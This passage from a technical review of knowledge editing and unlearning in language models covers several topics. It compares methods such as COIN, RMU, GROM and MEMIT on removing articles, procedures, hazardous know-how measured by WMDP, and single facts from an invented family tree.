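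According to Cao and colleagues, AnyEdit (2025) handles a long text by cutting it into consecutive chunks and editing one key token in each. Because attention carries information forward, the vector at that token also depends on the earlier chunks. A developer could then change the weights either by putting the resulting keys and targets into MEMIT's equation, which would give a closed-form edit with no subject token, or by training on them as UnKE does.

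### Context reliance

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on the raw AKEW texts and asked questions about each text in the order the answers appear. Accuracy fell steadily from the first questions to the last, by up to 56% on ROUGE.

Their explanation is context reliance, which means the model ties a fact to the text that preceded it in training and can't recall the fact without that text. Suppose a model is trained on text that gives Lionel Messi's date and place of birth, then his 2022 World Cup win. It may not answer "What did Messi win in 2022?" unless the birth details come first. To test this, the researchers put the preceding text back in front of the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely.

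They also give a proof for a simplified transformer whose prediction depends on one relevant token and one context token. After one training step, the model predicts the new word when both tokens are present but reverts to an older association when the context token is missing. This happens because the training step strengthens the link between the new word and the mixture of the two tokens, so either token alone is a poor match. The proof covers a single gradient step and doesn't apply directly to closed-form edits.

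Two simple remedies failed. Splitting the text into sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt the early ones badly, perhaps because it removed the context that identified "he". Training on paraphrases reduced accuracy throughout.

The team's remedy, COIN, adds a term that penalises the difference between the model's predictions from the full text and its predictions from only the last few tokens. A second term protects old knowledge with the K Kᵀ matrix that MEMIT uses. From the start of a text to its end, the ROUGE score fell by 22.9% with COIN, compared with 41.8% with plain fine-tuning. The paper reports this difference as a 45.2% reduction in context reliance. The researchers attribute the remaining drop to the fixed size of the short window.

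They also compared COIN with the other editors on Llama 3. The scores below combine precision and recall in ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of shared words.

| Method | Sentences to complete (AKEW) | Questions (AKEW) | Questions (UnKE's benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit on extracted triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
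| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

UnKE and AnyEdit did no better than the unedited model when the questions differed from the one used for the edit. Zhou and colleagues suspect that both methods bind the text to that one question. AlphaEdit, applied to extracted triples, roughly doubled the unedited model's score on two of the three tests, a more encouraging result for triples than AKEW's. In these tests, extracted triples conveyed facts, as opposed to wording, better than either method designed to replace them.

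### Inserting text and deleting it

All these experiments insert text, which works if one kind of prompt reliably elicits the new content. A deletion has to stop every prompt that somebody might plausibly try from eliciting the old content. For the stolen cup, these prompts include questions about the museum, the cup, the guard and crime in Lorn, as well as the article's opening words.

This difference makes UnKE's weakness much more serious. If a developer used UnKE to make a refusal the target answer to "What happened at the Velden Museum?", the model would probably refuse that question and close rewordings of it. But if edits are tied to the question as closely as Zhou and his co-authors found, the model would still answer "Who stole the Marrow Cup?"

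IKE, the most successful insertion method, does not help with deletion because it leaves the old content in the weights. The same is true of CoT2Edit, which trains a model to reason over edited facts and then retrieves those facts when a question comes in. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) present it in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* as a way to handle news and articles that closed-form editors cannot.

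Extraction errors matter more in deletion than in insertion. A fact that the extractor misses is absent after an insertion but stays in the model after a deletion. DocTER's figure of 89% also overstates how well the extractor works, because ChatGPT wrote each article around the one fact that the test looks for. An extractor is more likely to miss details mentioned in passing, which a deletion must also remove. Reversed triples would also be a problem in deletion. Editing at Rishi Sunak's name may not change how the model completes "The head of government of the United Kingdom is".

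Extra triples do less harm. Only 15% of ChatGPT's triples and 4% of the language tools' triples matched DocTER's planted facts, but a triple counts as a mistake here even if it states something else in the article. If the request is to delete the whole article, many of those other statements belong in the forget set.

The shared key should also be less of a problem, since deletions can share one refusal, as in Li and colleagues' query merging. But a refusal attached to "Velden Museum" may also block facts from other sources, such as the museum's opening hours.

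Those other sources create a further difficulty for deletion that insertion doesn't have. The museum's location also appears in guidebooks, and the newspaper has no claim to it. A developer would have to work out which facts the model learned only from this article, and no extractor can do this from the text alone. The problem is harder with a novel, whose facts form a graph in which some imply others.

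Removing the wording is a different task because it doesn't involve subjects or objects. The model has to stop continuing the text, and the natural key is the vector at the point where the continuation begins. One edit near the start might stop a model from reciting the article from the beginning, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving the fourth sentence when a user types the third, so the text needs keys at many points. Private Memorization Editing acts on the same kind of connection, breaking the link between a passage and the personal data that follows it.

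This approach may work for an article but not for a book. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 independent directions for everything it stores. A novel of 100,000 tokens, cut into blocks of 40 with one key each, would need 2,500 keys. Unless many of these keys point in similar directions, they would span about two fifths of the space, and deleting the novel would also change any retained text whose keys have components in those directions. Larger blocks would need fewer keys but leave more points from which the model could resume the text.

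Context reliance matters mainly for testing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may also affect what models learn in their original training, though they haven't shown this. If it does, a model might seem to have forgotten an article because it fails every plain question, but still answer correctly when the prompt includes the preceding paragraph. Conversely, gradient-based unlearning on the full article could tie the forgetting to the article's own context, so that the model fails to continue the text but still answers a short question about it. ROME partly guards against this by averaging the key over random texts.

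To test whether a closed-form edit has deleted an article, a developer would need to start with an article that the model can both recite and answer questions about. The prompts should include passages from several points in the text, questions on each detail with and without the preceding paragraph, and a request for a summary. The best comparison would be a model trained on the same data except for that article, like TOFU's reference model. This comparison would show how much of the story the model could have learned from other newspapers.

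## Deleting procedures and hazardous know-how

A developer may also want to delete an ability, such as helping people carry out a certain kind of attack, regardless of which facts the model would use to help. A model learns such an ability from many texts and can then answer questions that none of them covered.

Meng and colleagues, who developed MEMIT, listed procedures among the kinds of knowledge that their subject-relation-object format does not cover. Baking a sourdough loaf is a harmless example of a procedure that does not fit this format.

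### A loaf of bread as triples

The table takes instructions from a simple recipe and gives the triple that an extraction program would probably produce for each.

| Instruction | Likely triple | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the starter has doubled, then mix the dough. | (starter, doubles in, volume) | The order of the two steps |
| Use 70 g of water for every 100 g of flour. | (dough, contains, 70 g of water) | The ratio |
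| Add the salt half an hour after mixing. | (dough, contains, salt) | The delay |
| Let the dough grow by half, which takes about five hours at 24 °C and longer in a cool kitchen. | (dough, rises for, five hours) | The test for readiness and the effect of temperature |
| If the dough has spread flat, bake it in a tin. | (dough, goes into, tin) | The condition, and that this is a rescue |
| Otherwise, bake it in a covered pot. | (dough, goes into, pot) | The condition |

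The last two triples have the same subject and relation but different objects, and MEMIT does not accept such a pair in one batch. These triples conflict only because they omit the recipe's conditions.

A more careful notation can keep some of this. (Mixing, comes before, salting) preserves the order, and (500 g of flour, needs, 350 g of water) preserves one case of the ratio. But the ratio applies to any weight of flour, and each weight needs its own triple. These triples also make poor edits, because a closed-form method reads its key at the subject, and few people asking how to bake bread start their question with "mixing".

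Even a complete set of triples for a bread recipe would be a bad forget set. Unlike the capital of France, an amount in a recipe has a range of right answers, so a model edited to stop answering "70 g" may answer "72 g", which makes equally good bread. The edit may also damage knowledge of pizza and brioche that should be kept, because the model uses the same key at "dough" for them.

Knowledge of how to fix failures is even harder to delete. If someone writes, "It's cold in here and nothing has happened for six hours," a model can answer from the general fact that yeast works slowly in the cold. The question doesn't mention sourdough, and the fact is as relevant to brewing and biology as to bread. Asking the model for the six instructions wouldn't reveal that it can still help in this way. A better test would be whether a beginner can bake a loaf with the model's help.

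### Moving the edit to the verb or the object

Common-sense statements also lack a named subject, so it is unclear which token the key should be read from. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 models judge whether short statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" or "Furnishings make noise" were true. The unmodified GPT-2 XL was right about half the time, so the team first fine-tuned it on the task, which raised its accuracy to 77% on the PEP3k dataset and 74% on 20Q. They then used MEMIT to correct the remaining mistakes, reading the key at the last token of the subject, the verb or the object.

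They used one set of statements to choose the layers for each position, then applied the same settings to a new set. The table shows GPT-2 XL's results on the new set. "Score" is F1, which combines precision and recall. "Fixed" is the share of earlier mistakes that the method corrected, and "broken" is the share of earlier correct judgements that it made wrong.

| Method | PEP3k: score | Fixed | Broken | 20Q: score | Fixed | Broken |
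|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.5 | n/a | n/a | 75.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Further fine-tuning | 80.9 | 50.8% | 9.8% | 77.4 | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Edit at the subject | 84.7 | 77.2% | 13.0% | 86.5 | 65.7% | 6.9% |
| Edit at the verb | 91.9 | 88.3% | 7.0% | 79.0 | 35.9% | 7.1% |
| Edit at the object | 86.7 | 72.8% | 9.0% | 88.1 | 76.6% | 8.2% |

So an edit can work without a named subject, and the subject was not the best position in either dataset. The verb was the best position on PEP3k but the worst on 20Q. For 20Q, the subject was best on the statements used to choose the settings, but the object was best on the new ones. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a single best position exists.

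They also tested related statements for the mistakes that both of their GPT-2 models had made, and these results matter more for deletion. On 20Q, an edit at the subject raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 57% on statements where a synonym replaced the verb, and from 29% to 59% where one replaced the object. Where a synonym replaced the subject, accuracy rose only from 33% to 34%. Edits at the verb and at the object also largely failed to carry over to synonyms of the word that supplied the key.

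Side effects are also more common when the subject is the same. After an edit at the subject, 29% of judgements about the same subject with a different object changed when they should not have, compared with 13% when the subject was different. If the same holds for bread-making, an edit at "knead" would probably miss "work the dough" and could affect kneading clay.

The edits also barely changed how often the model accepted statements that explain the right answer, such as "Inanimate objects cannot make noise". On 20Q, it accepted 39% of these before any edit and between 38% and 42% afterwards. An edit could change the model's verdict on a sentence without changing its beliefs about the things in the sentence.

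These experiments corrected judgements rather than deleting them, and it isn't obvious what deletion would mean here. A model that has forgotten whether soil absorbs oil should answer at random if its only options are "true" and "false". All the experiments used GPT-2 models, and the attempts to fix mistakes covered only this true-or-false task.

This difficulty is greater for concepts and events. "Sunglasses block sun" is about a whole class of objects, so deleting it should change what the model concludes about a particular pair of sunglasses that the statement doesn't mention. "A man swallows a paintball" describes an event, in which the man, the swallowing and the paintball could each supply a key. A procedure consists of many such events, and the results above give no reason to expect that one position would suit them all.

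### How WMDP defines a request

Researchers who want to remove hazardous know-how have mostly avoided these choices by describing the request differently. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version has 4,157 questions. More recent work uses a smaller set, which has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

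The questions measure whether the deletion worked, and a separate corpus defines what to delete. For biology, the team collected the scientific papers the questions were based on, and for cybersecurity, they collected relevant passages from GitHub. They assumed that the unlearning method would not have access to the questions, because it should remove a whole area of knowledge given only a limited sample of it. They did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

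A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material, and specialists removed any questions they considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive questions.

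Papers describe what WMDP measures in different ways. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a test of forgetting factual knowledge in a domain. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes it as a test of suppressing a capability rather than facts about particular entities. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. In the recipe example, the questions test whether a model knows about flour, starters and ovens, but not whether it could guide someone through baking a loaf.

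### Changing representations of whole documents

The same paper introduced the unlearning method that became the usual baseline, called CUT in one version of the paper and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in later work. This gradient-based method trains the model so that its internal vectors become useless when it processes hazardous text but remain unchanged when it processes ordinary text.

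Let M₀(x) be the vectors that the original model produces at one chosen layer for a document x, and M(x) the vectors from the model in training. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

- On the hazardous corpus, ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖², where h is a direction that should disrupt the model's knowledge and c sets how far to push.
- On ordinary text, α‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², where α sets how strongly to protect the old behaviour.

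CUT computes h by subtracting the model's vector for the prompt "You are an expert at" from its vector for "You are a novice at", with each prompt followed by a keyword for the topic. RMU instead steers the vectors for hazardous text towards one fixed random direction. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

This procedure needs only two sets of text, with no subject, relation or object, so there is no key position to choose. The table shows its results. Random guessing would score 25 on WMDP. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. The other three rows for Zephyr show earlier unlearning methods.

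| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| with SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi (34 billion parameters) | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

On MMLU, Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, a difference the average doesn't show. The loss probably happened because the ordinary text used in training came from Wikipedia and contained little about harmless virology for training to preserve. The team had collected such material but found that CUT worked worse with it, because the model relearned some of what it was meant to forget.

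Later methods also reduce the WMDP score to chance with a moderate loss of general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compares four of them on Zephyr, each tuned to score about 25% on WMDP. Three scored about 54% on MMLU, and the fourth, which was designed to resist relearning, fell to 41%.

But a chance-level score is weak evidence of deletion. Gated redirection changes the model's internal vectors while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, yet it reduced Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point. Shankar and colleagues report that Lucki and colleagues, with full access to an unlearned model, brought its biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

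### Closed-form edits on WMDP

Two closed-form methods have results on the WMDP benchmark, and neither uses triples. There appear to be no published results on it for ROME, MEMIT or any other triple-based editor. Shankar and colleagues report none in their review of model editing, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* mentions WMDP but tests only on TOFU.

In *GROM*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) compared their method with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn on TOFU and zsRE, where each example is a separate fact. They left these methods out of the WMDP comparison because WMDP provides no triples.

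GROM edits the same MLP matrix as MEMIT, and its equation looks familiar:

Δ = (a/s) D Kₓᵀ A⁻¹, where A = (b/r) Kᵣ Kᵣᵀ + (a/s) Kₓ Kₓᵀ + μI

- Kₓ holds s keys from the material to forget, and Kᵣ holds r keys from the material to keep.
- D holds the change that the layer's output should undergo for each key to forget.
- The numbers a and b weight forgetting against keeping, and μ penalises large edits.

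GROM differs in where its inputs come from. It can take a key from every token of a document, so it needs no subject token, and it sets D by a fixed rule instead of searching for a target value for each fact. For generated text, the rule lowers the score of each token that the model should no longer produce. Lowering those scores has little effect on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter, so for WMDP, GROM uses one random direction u for every key, much as RMU does.

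This choice simplifies the equation a great deal. If every column of D is c·u, then D Kₓᵀ equals c·s·u k̄ᵀ, where k̄ is the average of all the keys to forget. The update becomes

Δ = a c u k̄ᵀ A⁻¹

However many documents went into it, this matrix has rank one, like a single ROME edit. For any input x, the edited layer adds the vector u, scaled by how much x resembles the average piece of hazardous text. In a ROME edit, the scale depends instead on how much x resembles the representation of one subject's name.

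GROM edited one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 12 seconds, reducing accuracy from 73% to 29% on the biology questions and from 65% to 55% on MMLU. NPO, the best gradient-based method in the comparison, reduced accuracy to 27% on biology and 51% on MMLU after 24 minutes of training.

The result is less impressive than it looks. GROM took its keys to forget from the WMDP biology questions, a practice Li, Pan and colleagues had ruled out, so the score doesn't show that the edit reaches hazardous knowledge outside the test. The WMDP comparison also omits RMU, the method built for this benchmark. The ten-point loss on MMLU is large next to the 1.5 points Zephyr lost with CUT, although the models differ.

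Reading keys at every token may also help with ordinary facts. On zsRE, a question set where the triple-based editors had little effect on newer models, GROM reduced the average probability of the right answer in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 32.8% to 3.5%, while ZeroUnlearn reduced it only to 27.9%. Neighbouring facts hardly changed. GROM probably lowered the probability more partly because it suppresses every token of an answer, not just the first.

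*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tries to limit the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge. The method, OBU, pairs hazardous questions with harmless ones from the same field and finds the directions that carry 95% of the model's activity on the harmless ones. The closed-form version subtracts the part of a weight matrix that responds to the main directions of hazardous text, but only where this leaves the harmless directions unchanged. The harmless questions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left most of them free for the edit.

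The models kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched harmless questions. But accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in a Gemma model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in a Granite model. The edit removed about an eighth of Gemma's above-chance accuracy and half of Granite's. These results come from an October 2026 preprint by a single author, and nobody appears to have replicated them yet.

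### Harmless parts

These results fit an old objection to deleting dangerous knowledge, that most of it consists of harmless knowledge. Attackers and defenders of a computer network use largely the same facts, and Li, Pan and colleagues accept that unlearning in cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Even when no single fact in a plan is dangerous, the plan may be dangerous because of which facts it selects and how it orders them. The triples for sourdough failed to record that selection and order.

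The objection can be stated mathematically for closed-form edits, which add a matrix Δ to a layer's weights. Suppose the key for a dangerous combination is the sum of the keys x and y for two harmless facts. If the edit leaves both harmless facts exactly as they were, then Δx and Δy are zero. Because Δ is linear, Δ(x + y) = Δx + Δy = 0, so the edit can't change what the layer returns for the combination.

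GROM's equation gives a compromise in this case. Suppose the harmless keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally common, and the hazardous key is (1, 1), with a and b set to 1 and μ to 0.1. The hazardous key receives 77% of the intended push, and each harmless key receives 38%. If the model represents the combination with an extra component, making the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the hazardous key receives 93% of the push and each harmless key receives 12%.

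Selective deletion therefore depends on whether the model has a separate direction for the dangerous combination. It could have one, because transformer layers are nonlinear as a whole and can turn a combination into a new feature. Ronchetti argues that hazardous and harmless questions share most of their representation in the early and middle layers and separate mainly in the later ones, which is why he edits the last quarter of the network. Gemma's small loss suggests that even there, little of what it uses to answer the cybersecurity questions lies outside the harmless directions. Alternatively, the edit may have missed the layers that matter.

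### Removing a few specialised facts

If a procedure fails unless all its steps succeed, making one step much harder is enough to disrupt it, and the other steps don't have to be deleted. For example, a beginner could not bake a sourdough loaf with help from a model that had no information about keeping a starter alive, even if it still had everything about flour. Suppose a task has five steps, and a novice with the model's help independently completes each with a probability of 0.8. The chance of completing all five is about 33%. If the model stops being useful at one step and the probability there falls to 0.2, the chance of completing the whole task falls to about 8%.

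Li, Pan and colleagues built WMDP on this reasoning. They sort knowledge by how hazardous it is and aim to remove a middle band of specialised material, so that general science stays intact and the most dangerous applications become harder. For components with both harmful and harmless uses, they wrote questions about the parts that are mainly offensive.

Whether the reply works depends on how hard the deleted fact is to find elsewhere. Deleting a fact achieves little if anyone can find it with a quick search, and the WMDP paper by Li, Pan and colleagues says that a low-skilled person can easily find much of the material in some of its biology topics through ordinary online sources. A capable model might also infer the missing fact from its remaining knowledge. The reply is stronger for help that is harder to find, such as advice on why a particular attempt failed. The same paper names this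 kind of troubleshooting as one way AI could increase biological risk, but it is also the part of a procedure that triples capture worst.

Triples would suit a reply that gives a specialised fact better than they suit a whole procedure. Such a fact often has a named subject and a definite answer, and MEMIT can handle a short list of these facts as a forget set. An extractor could produce candidate triples from the papers in the forget corpus, with some errors, and specialists could choose among them.

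But the finished list would contain the facts that matter most to an attacker. The developer would have to protect it as carefully as the knowledge it was meant to remove, so outsiders couldn't use it to check the deletion. A corpus of published papers carries less of this risk because the critical facts are scattered among thousands of others.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the material out of the model by removing it from the training data. Filtering works on whole documents, so like RMU it needs no triples. It also avoids leaving suppressed knowledge in the weights that an attacker can recover. Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. Filtering meets that standard to the extent that it catches the material, because the model never trains on what was removed.

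Filtering still requires deciding which documents are too dangerous, and a virology textbook poses the same difficulty here as it does for unlearning. The filter may keep a document that contains one of the specialised facts, and when it removes a document, the harmless contents are lost too. A model trained on the remaining documents could also assemble a procedure from harmless parts, as could any model with enough general knowledge.

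Li, Pan and colleagues also note that most people who use a model have no say in how its developer chose the training data, and that anyone who can train the model further can put the missing knowledge back. Unlearning has the second problem too, since they found that CUT doesn't stop people from retraining a model whose weights are public. Unlearning helps more when the developer keeps the weights private and can repeat it after each round of customer training.

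After unlearning, the developer also still has the original model. The WMDP paper suggests giving the public the unlearned version and letting vetted security professionals and virologists use the full one. A developer who filtered the training data instead would have to train two models to offer the same choice.

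## Deleting one fact from a family tree

Family relationships suit triples much better than recipes do. "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" has a named subject, one relation and a definite answer, so a developer can give it to ROME or MEMIT unchanged. But even if the edit works and the model can no longer complete the sentence, it may still store the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who learns those two facts can work out the deleted one.

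*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family to introduce a stricter kind of deletion, in which the remaining facts must not imply the deleted one.

### Deductive closure and minimal sets

Call the set of triples that a model knows F. A set of rules connects them, and one of the rules is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

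where ∧ means "and". If X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of F, written Ω(F), is F together with everything that the rules yield from it, including what follows from facts that the rules have only just added. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains F and to which the rules can add nothing new.

Let t be the target fact and U the set of facts that a method removes, requested or not. The remaining facts are F \ U, those in F that are not in U.

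- Deep unlearning means that t is not in Ω(F \ U), so nobody can deduce it from the retained facts with these rules.
- Superficial unlearning removes t itself but leaves facts that imply it.
- A minimal deep unlearning set is a U that achieves deep unlearning and would fail if it lacked any one of its members.

One can find the minimal sets for Camila's family by hand. Suppose first that the model knows only the child, husband and father facts. Deleting the child fact alone is superficial. Deleting the child and father facts is enough, because the marriage implies nothing about Wyatt. Deleting the child and husband facts is also enough. Deleting all three works, but that set isn't minimal.

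The developer has more to delete if the model has also learned the relationship from Wyatt's side, as (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores). Another rule derives the child fact from this triple alone, so the developer must delete it whatever else they choose to delete. If the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, it can recover the husband fact from that triple, assuming a rule connects the two.

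| Facts known besides the child fact | Facts to delete along with the child fact |
|---|---|
| Husband, father | Father, or husband |
| Husband, father, mother | Mother and father, or mother and husband |
| Husband, father, mother, wife | Mother and father, or mother, husband and wife |

In the last row, one minimal set has three facts and the other has four, counting the child fact. "Minimal" therefore doesn't mean "smallest".

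Each relative can add another way to deduce the target fact. If Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and the model has learned that Camila is Nora's mother, the target follows from those two facts, because under one of the rules a woman's child's brother is also her child. The developer must then also delete either the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister or the fact that Camila is Nora's mother. Wu and colleagues report that deep unlearning of a single fact in their data can require removing more than ten facts.

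The result also depends on the rules. Their paper lists ten for concluding that one person is another's child, but the list omits the husband-and-father rule from their own example, and two of the rules, as printed, would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. These are probably misprints, but anyone repeating the experiment should check which rules the code applies.

### A hundred invented people

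Wu and colleagues first considered using real databases but found them too incomplete. Some entries recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. It was also hard to find a prompt that reliably showed whether a model knew a given fact.

A program generated the family network, which covers 100 fictitious people over four generations. It has 400 family facts in 11 relations, from child and father to aunt and niece, and another 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. A set of 48 rules connects the family facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models on all of this until the models had memorised it, then picked five facts from each relation as targets, giving 55 deletions of a single fact each.

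The researchers test whether a model knows a fact by asking a question such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", where the answer is "Father". The question supplies both names and asks for the relation. A model could fail it and still correctly complete "Reid Perry's father is called", so a fact that counts as removed may still be available in another form.

The researchers score each deletion on two measures. If M is a minimal deep unlearning set, then

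- recall is the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all the minimal sets, meaning the share of the best-matching minimal set that the method removed;
- accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows.

Suppose the model knows the mother fact, and a method removes the child and husband facts. The best-matching minimal set is the child, mother and husband facts, so recall is two thirds. But the mother fact still implies the target in one step. Any recall below 1 means that the retained facts still imply the target, because the method hasn't removed a complete minimal set. The threshold is nevertheless 0.8, so a method could pass the test and leave the target deducible.

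Finding the best-matching set exactly can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on large cases. The team therefore builds minimal sets at random. For each way of deducing the target, the algorithm picks one of the facts involved, does the same for every way of deducing that fact, and then discards any picks it didn't need. For more than half of the facts, this produced between 6 and 17 different sets. If the search misses the best match, the method's true recall is higher than reported.

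### Four gradient-based methods

Wu and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three other methods:

- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the target text, as gradient ascent does, but measures the drop against the original model, which limits how far the model drifts.
- Task vector trains a copy of the model until it overfits to the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.
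- Who's Harry Potter uses the same kind of overfitted copy, but to lower the probabilities of the words that the copy favours.

Each method has a strength setting, and raising it increases recall but lowers accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
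| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

On average over the 55 deletions, no method reached 0.8 on both measures for any model, though results for individual facts may have been better. Even the best result, 0.77, is poor, because with about 700 facts in the data, it means losing around 160 other facts to remove one.

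Superficial unlearning was much easier. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact without a significant loss of accuracy. When the researchers ran gradient ascent until recall reached 0.8, most of the damage was to the family facts. The two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

The experiment is a harsh test because the methods received only the target, not the other facts that implied it, so they could remove those facts only as a side effect. Gradient-based unlearning does seem to spread somewhat to connected facts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how entangled facts about Harry Potter and US senators were with a model's other knowledge. Before unlearning, models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other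 outputs, the relationship reversed. In the family tree, this spread was too imprecise to be useful.

### What a closed-form edit would reach

None of the four methods is closed-form. Nobody appears to have tried ROME or MEMIT on the family tree, but the equation allows a prediction.

To delete the child fact, MEMIT reads its key at the end of "Camila Flores". The model looks up the father fact at a different key, the one at the end of "Wyatt Ross". Let k be Camila's key and k′ be Wyatt's, with C = K Kᵀ as before. A single edit changes the layer's output for Wyatt's key by this fraction of the intended change:

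kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C is 0.1 times the identity, Camila's key is (1, 0) and Wyatt's is (0, 1), the fraction is zero, and the layer returns the same output for Wyatt as before. If Wyatt's key is instead (0.2, 0.98), which overlaps slightly with Camila's, the fraction is 18%. The fraction depends only on the keys, because the equation has no term for what one fact implies about another. The father fact appears in the equation, if at all, as part of the K Kᵀ that the edit tries to preserve.

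The husband fact is different because its subject is also Camila, so a refusal at her name would probably block it along with the rest of her record, as with Ines Talvorn. In the simplest version of the example, the child and husband facts together form a minimal deep unlearning set, so one edit at Camila's key could achieve deep unlearning by accident. But if the model knows the mother fact, that edit isn't enough, because the mother fact is stored under Wyatt's name.

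The developer could also compute a minimal set in advance and give it to MEMIT as one batch. Triples are very useful here because the rules operate on them and the editor takes them as input. The 700 facts average about seven per person. Suppose a minimal set has ten facts with ten different subjects, and each refusal wipes out everything under its subject's name. The model would lose about 70 facts, ten of them on purpose, and keep about 91% of the rest, which is much better than the result with gradient ascent.

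This estimate assumes that every refusal works and that the damage doesn't spread beyond the named people, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions. It also shows that accuracy is a lenient measure, since a model scoring 91% would have lost its entire records of ten people to forget one fact about one of them.

### Reversed relations

The argument from separate keys predicts that an edit will affect other facts about the same subject and miss logically connected facts about other subjects. Most of the evidence on this comes from inserting facts.

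Reversed relations are the closest match to the family tree, because the mother fact is the child fact in reverse. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) edited facts such as (Paris, capital of, France) so that the object became England, then asked the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?" A model that had learned the edit would answer Paris. They included only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer, such as London.

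After AlphaEdit edited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the model gave the new answer to 98.45% of the forward questions and 0.88% of the reversed ones. Most editors didn't even raise the probability of the desired answer to the reversed question. The reversed question's key is at "England", which the edit didn't affect.

A deletion has to remove the old fact in the reverse direction, whereas this benchmark tests whether a new fact appears in that direction. But both depend on a change at a key that the edit did not use, so the result very probably carries over. An edit to "Camila Flores's child is" will probably leave the model's answer to "Wyatt Ross's mother is" unchanged.

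The same failure can occur in models that don't read strictly from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) considers models that fill in masked words in any order and can therefore represent a fact in both directions. Even in these models, an update fitted to one key can fail to activate when someone asks the reverse question. The paper proposes building keys from both sides of the statement and installing both. In a deletion, this would mean treating the child fact and the mother fact as two edits.

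### Ripple effects and chains of facts

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, applies one edit, such as giving the musician Prince a new sibling, and then asks about related facts. Some of these should change, like the professions of Prince's siblings, while others, like who his mother is, should stay the same. The researchers counted only successful edits and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand.

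The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 XL after an edit, averaged over three sets of facts.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same subject stay the same | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Facts that follow logically from the edit change | 26.5% | 29.0% |
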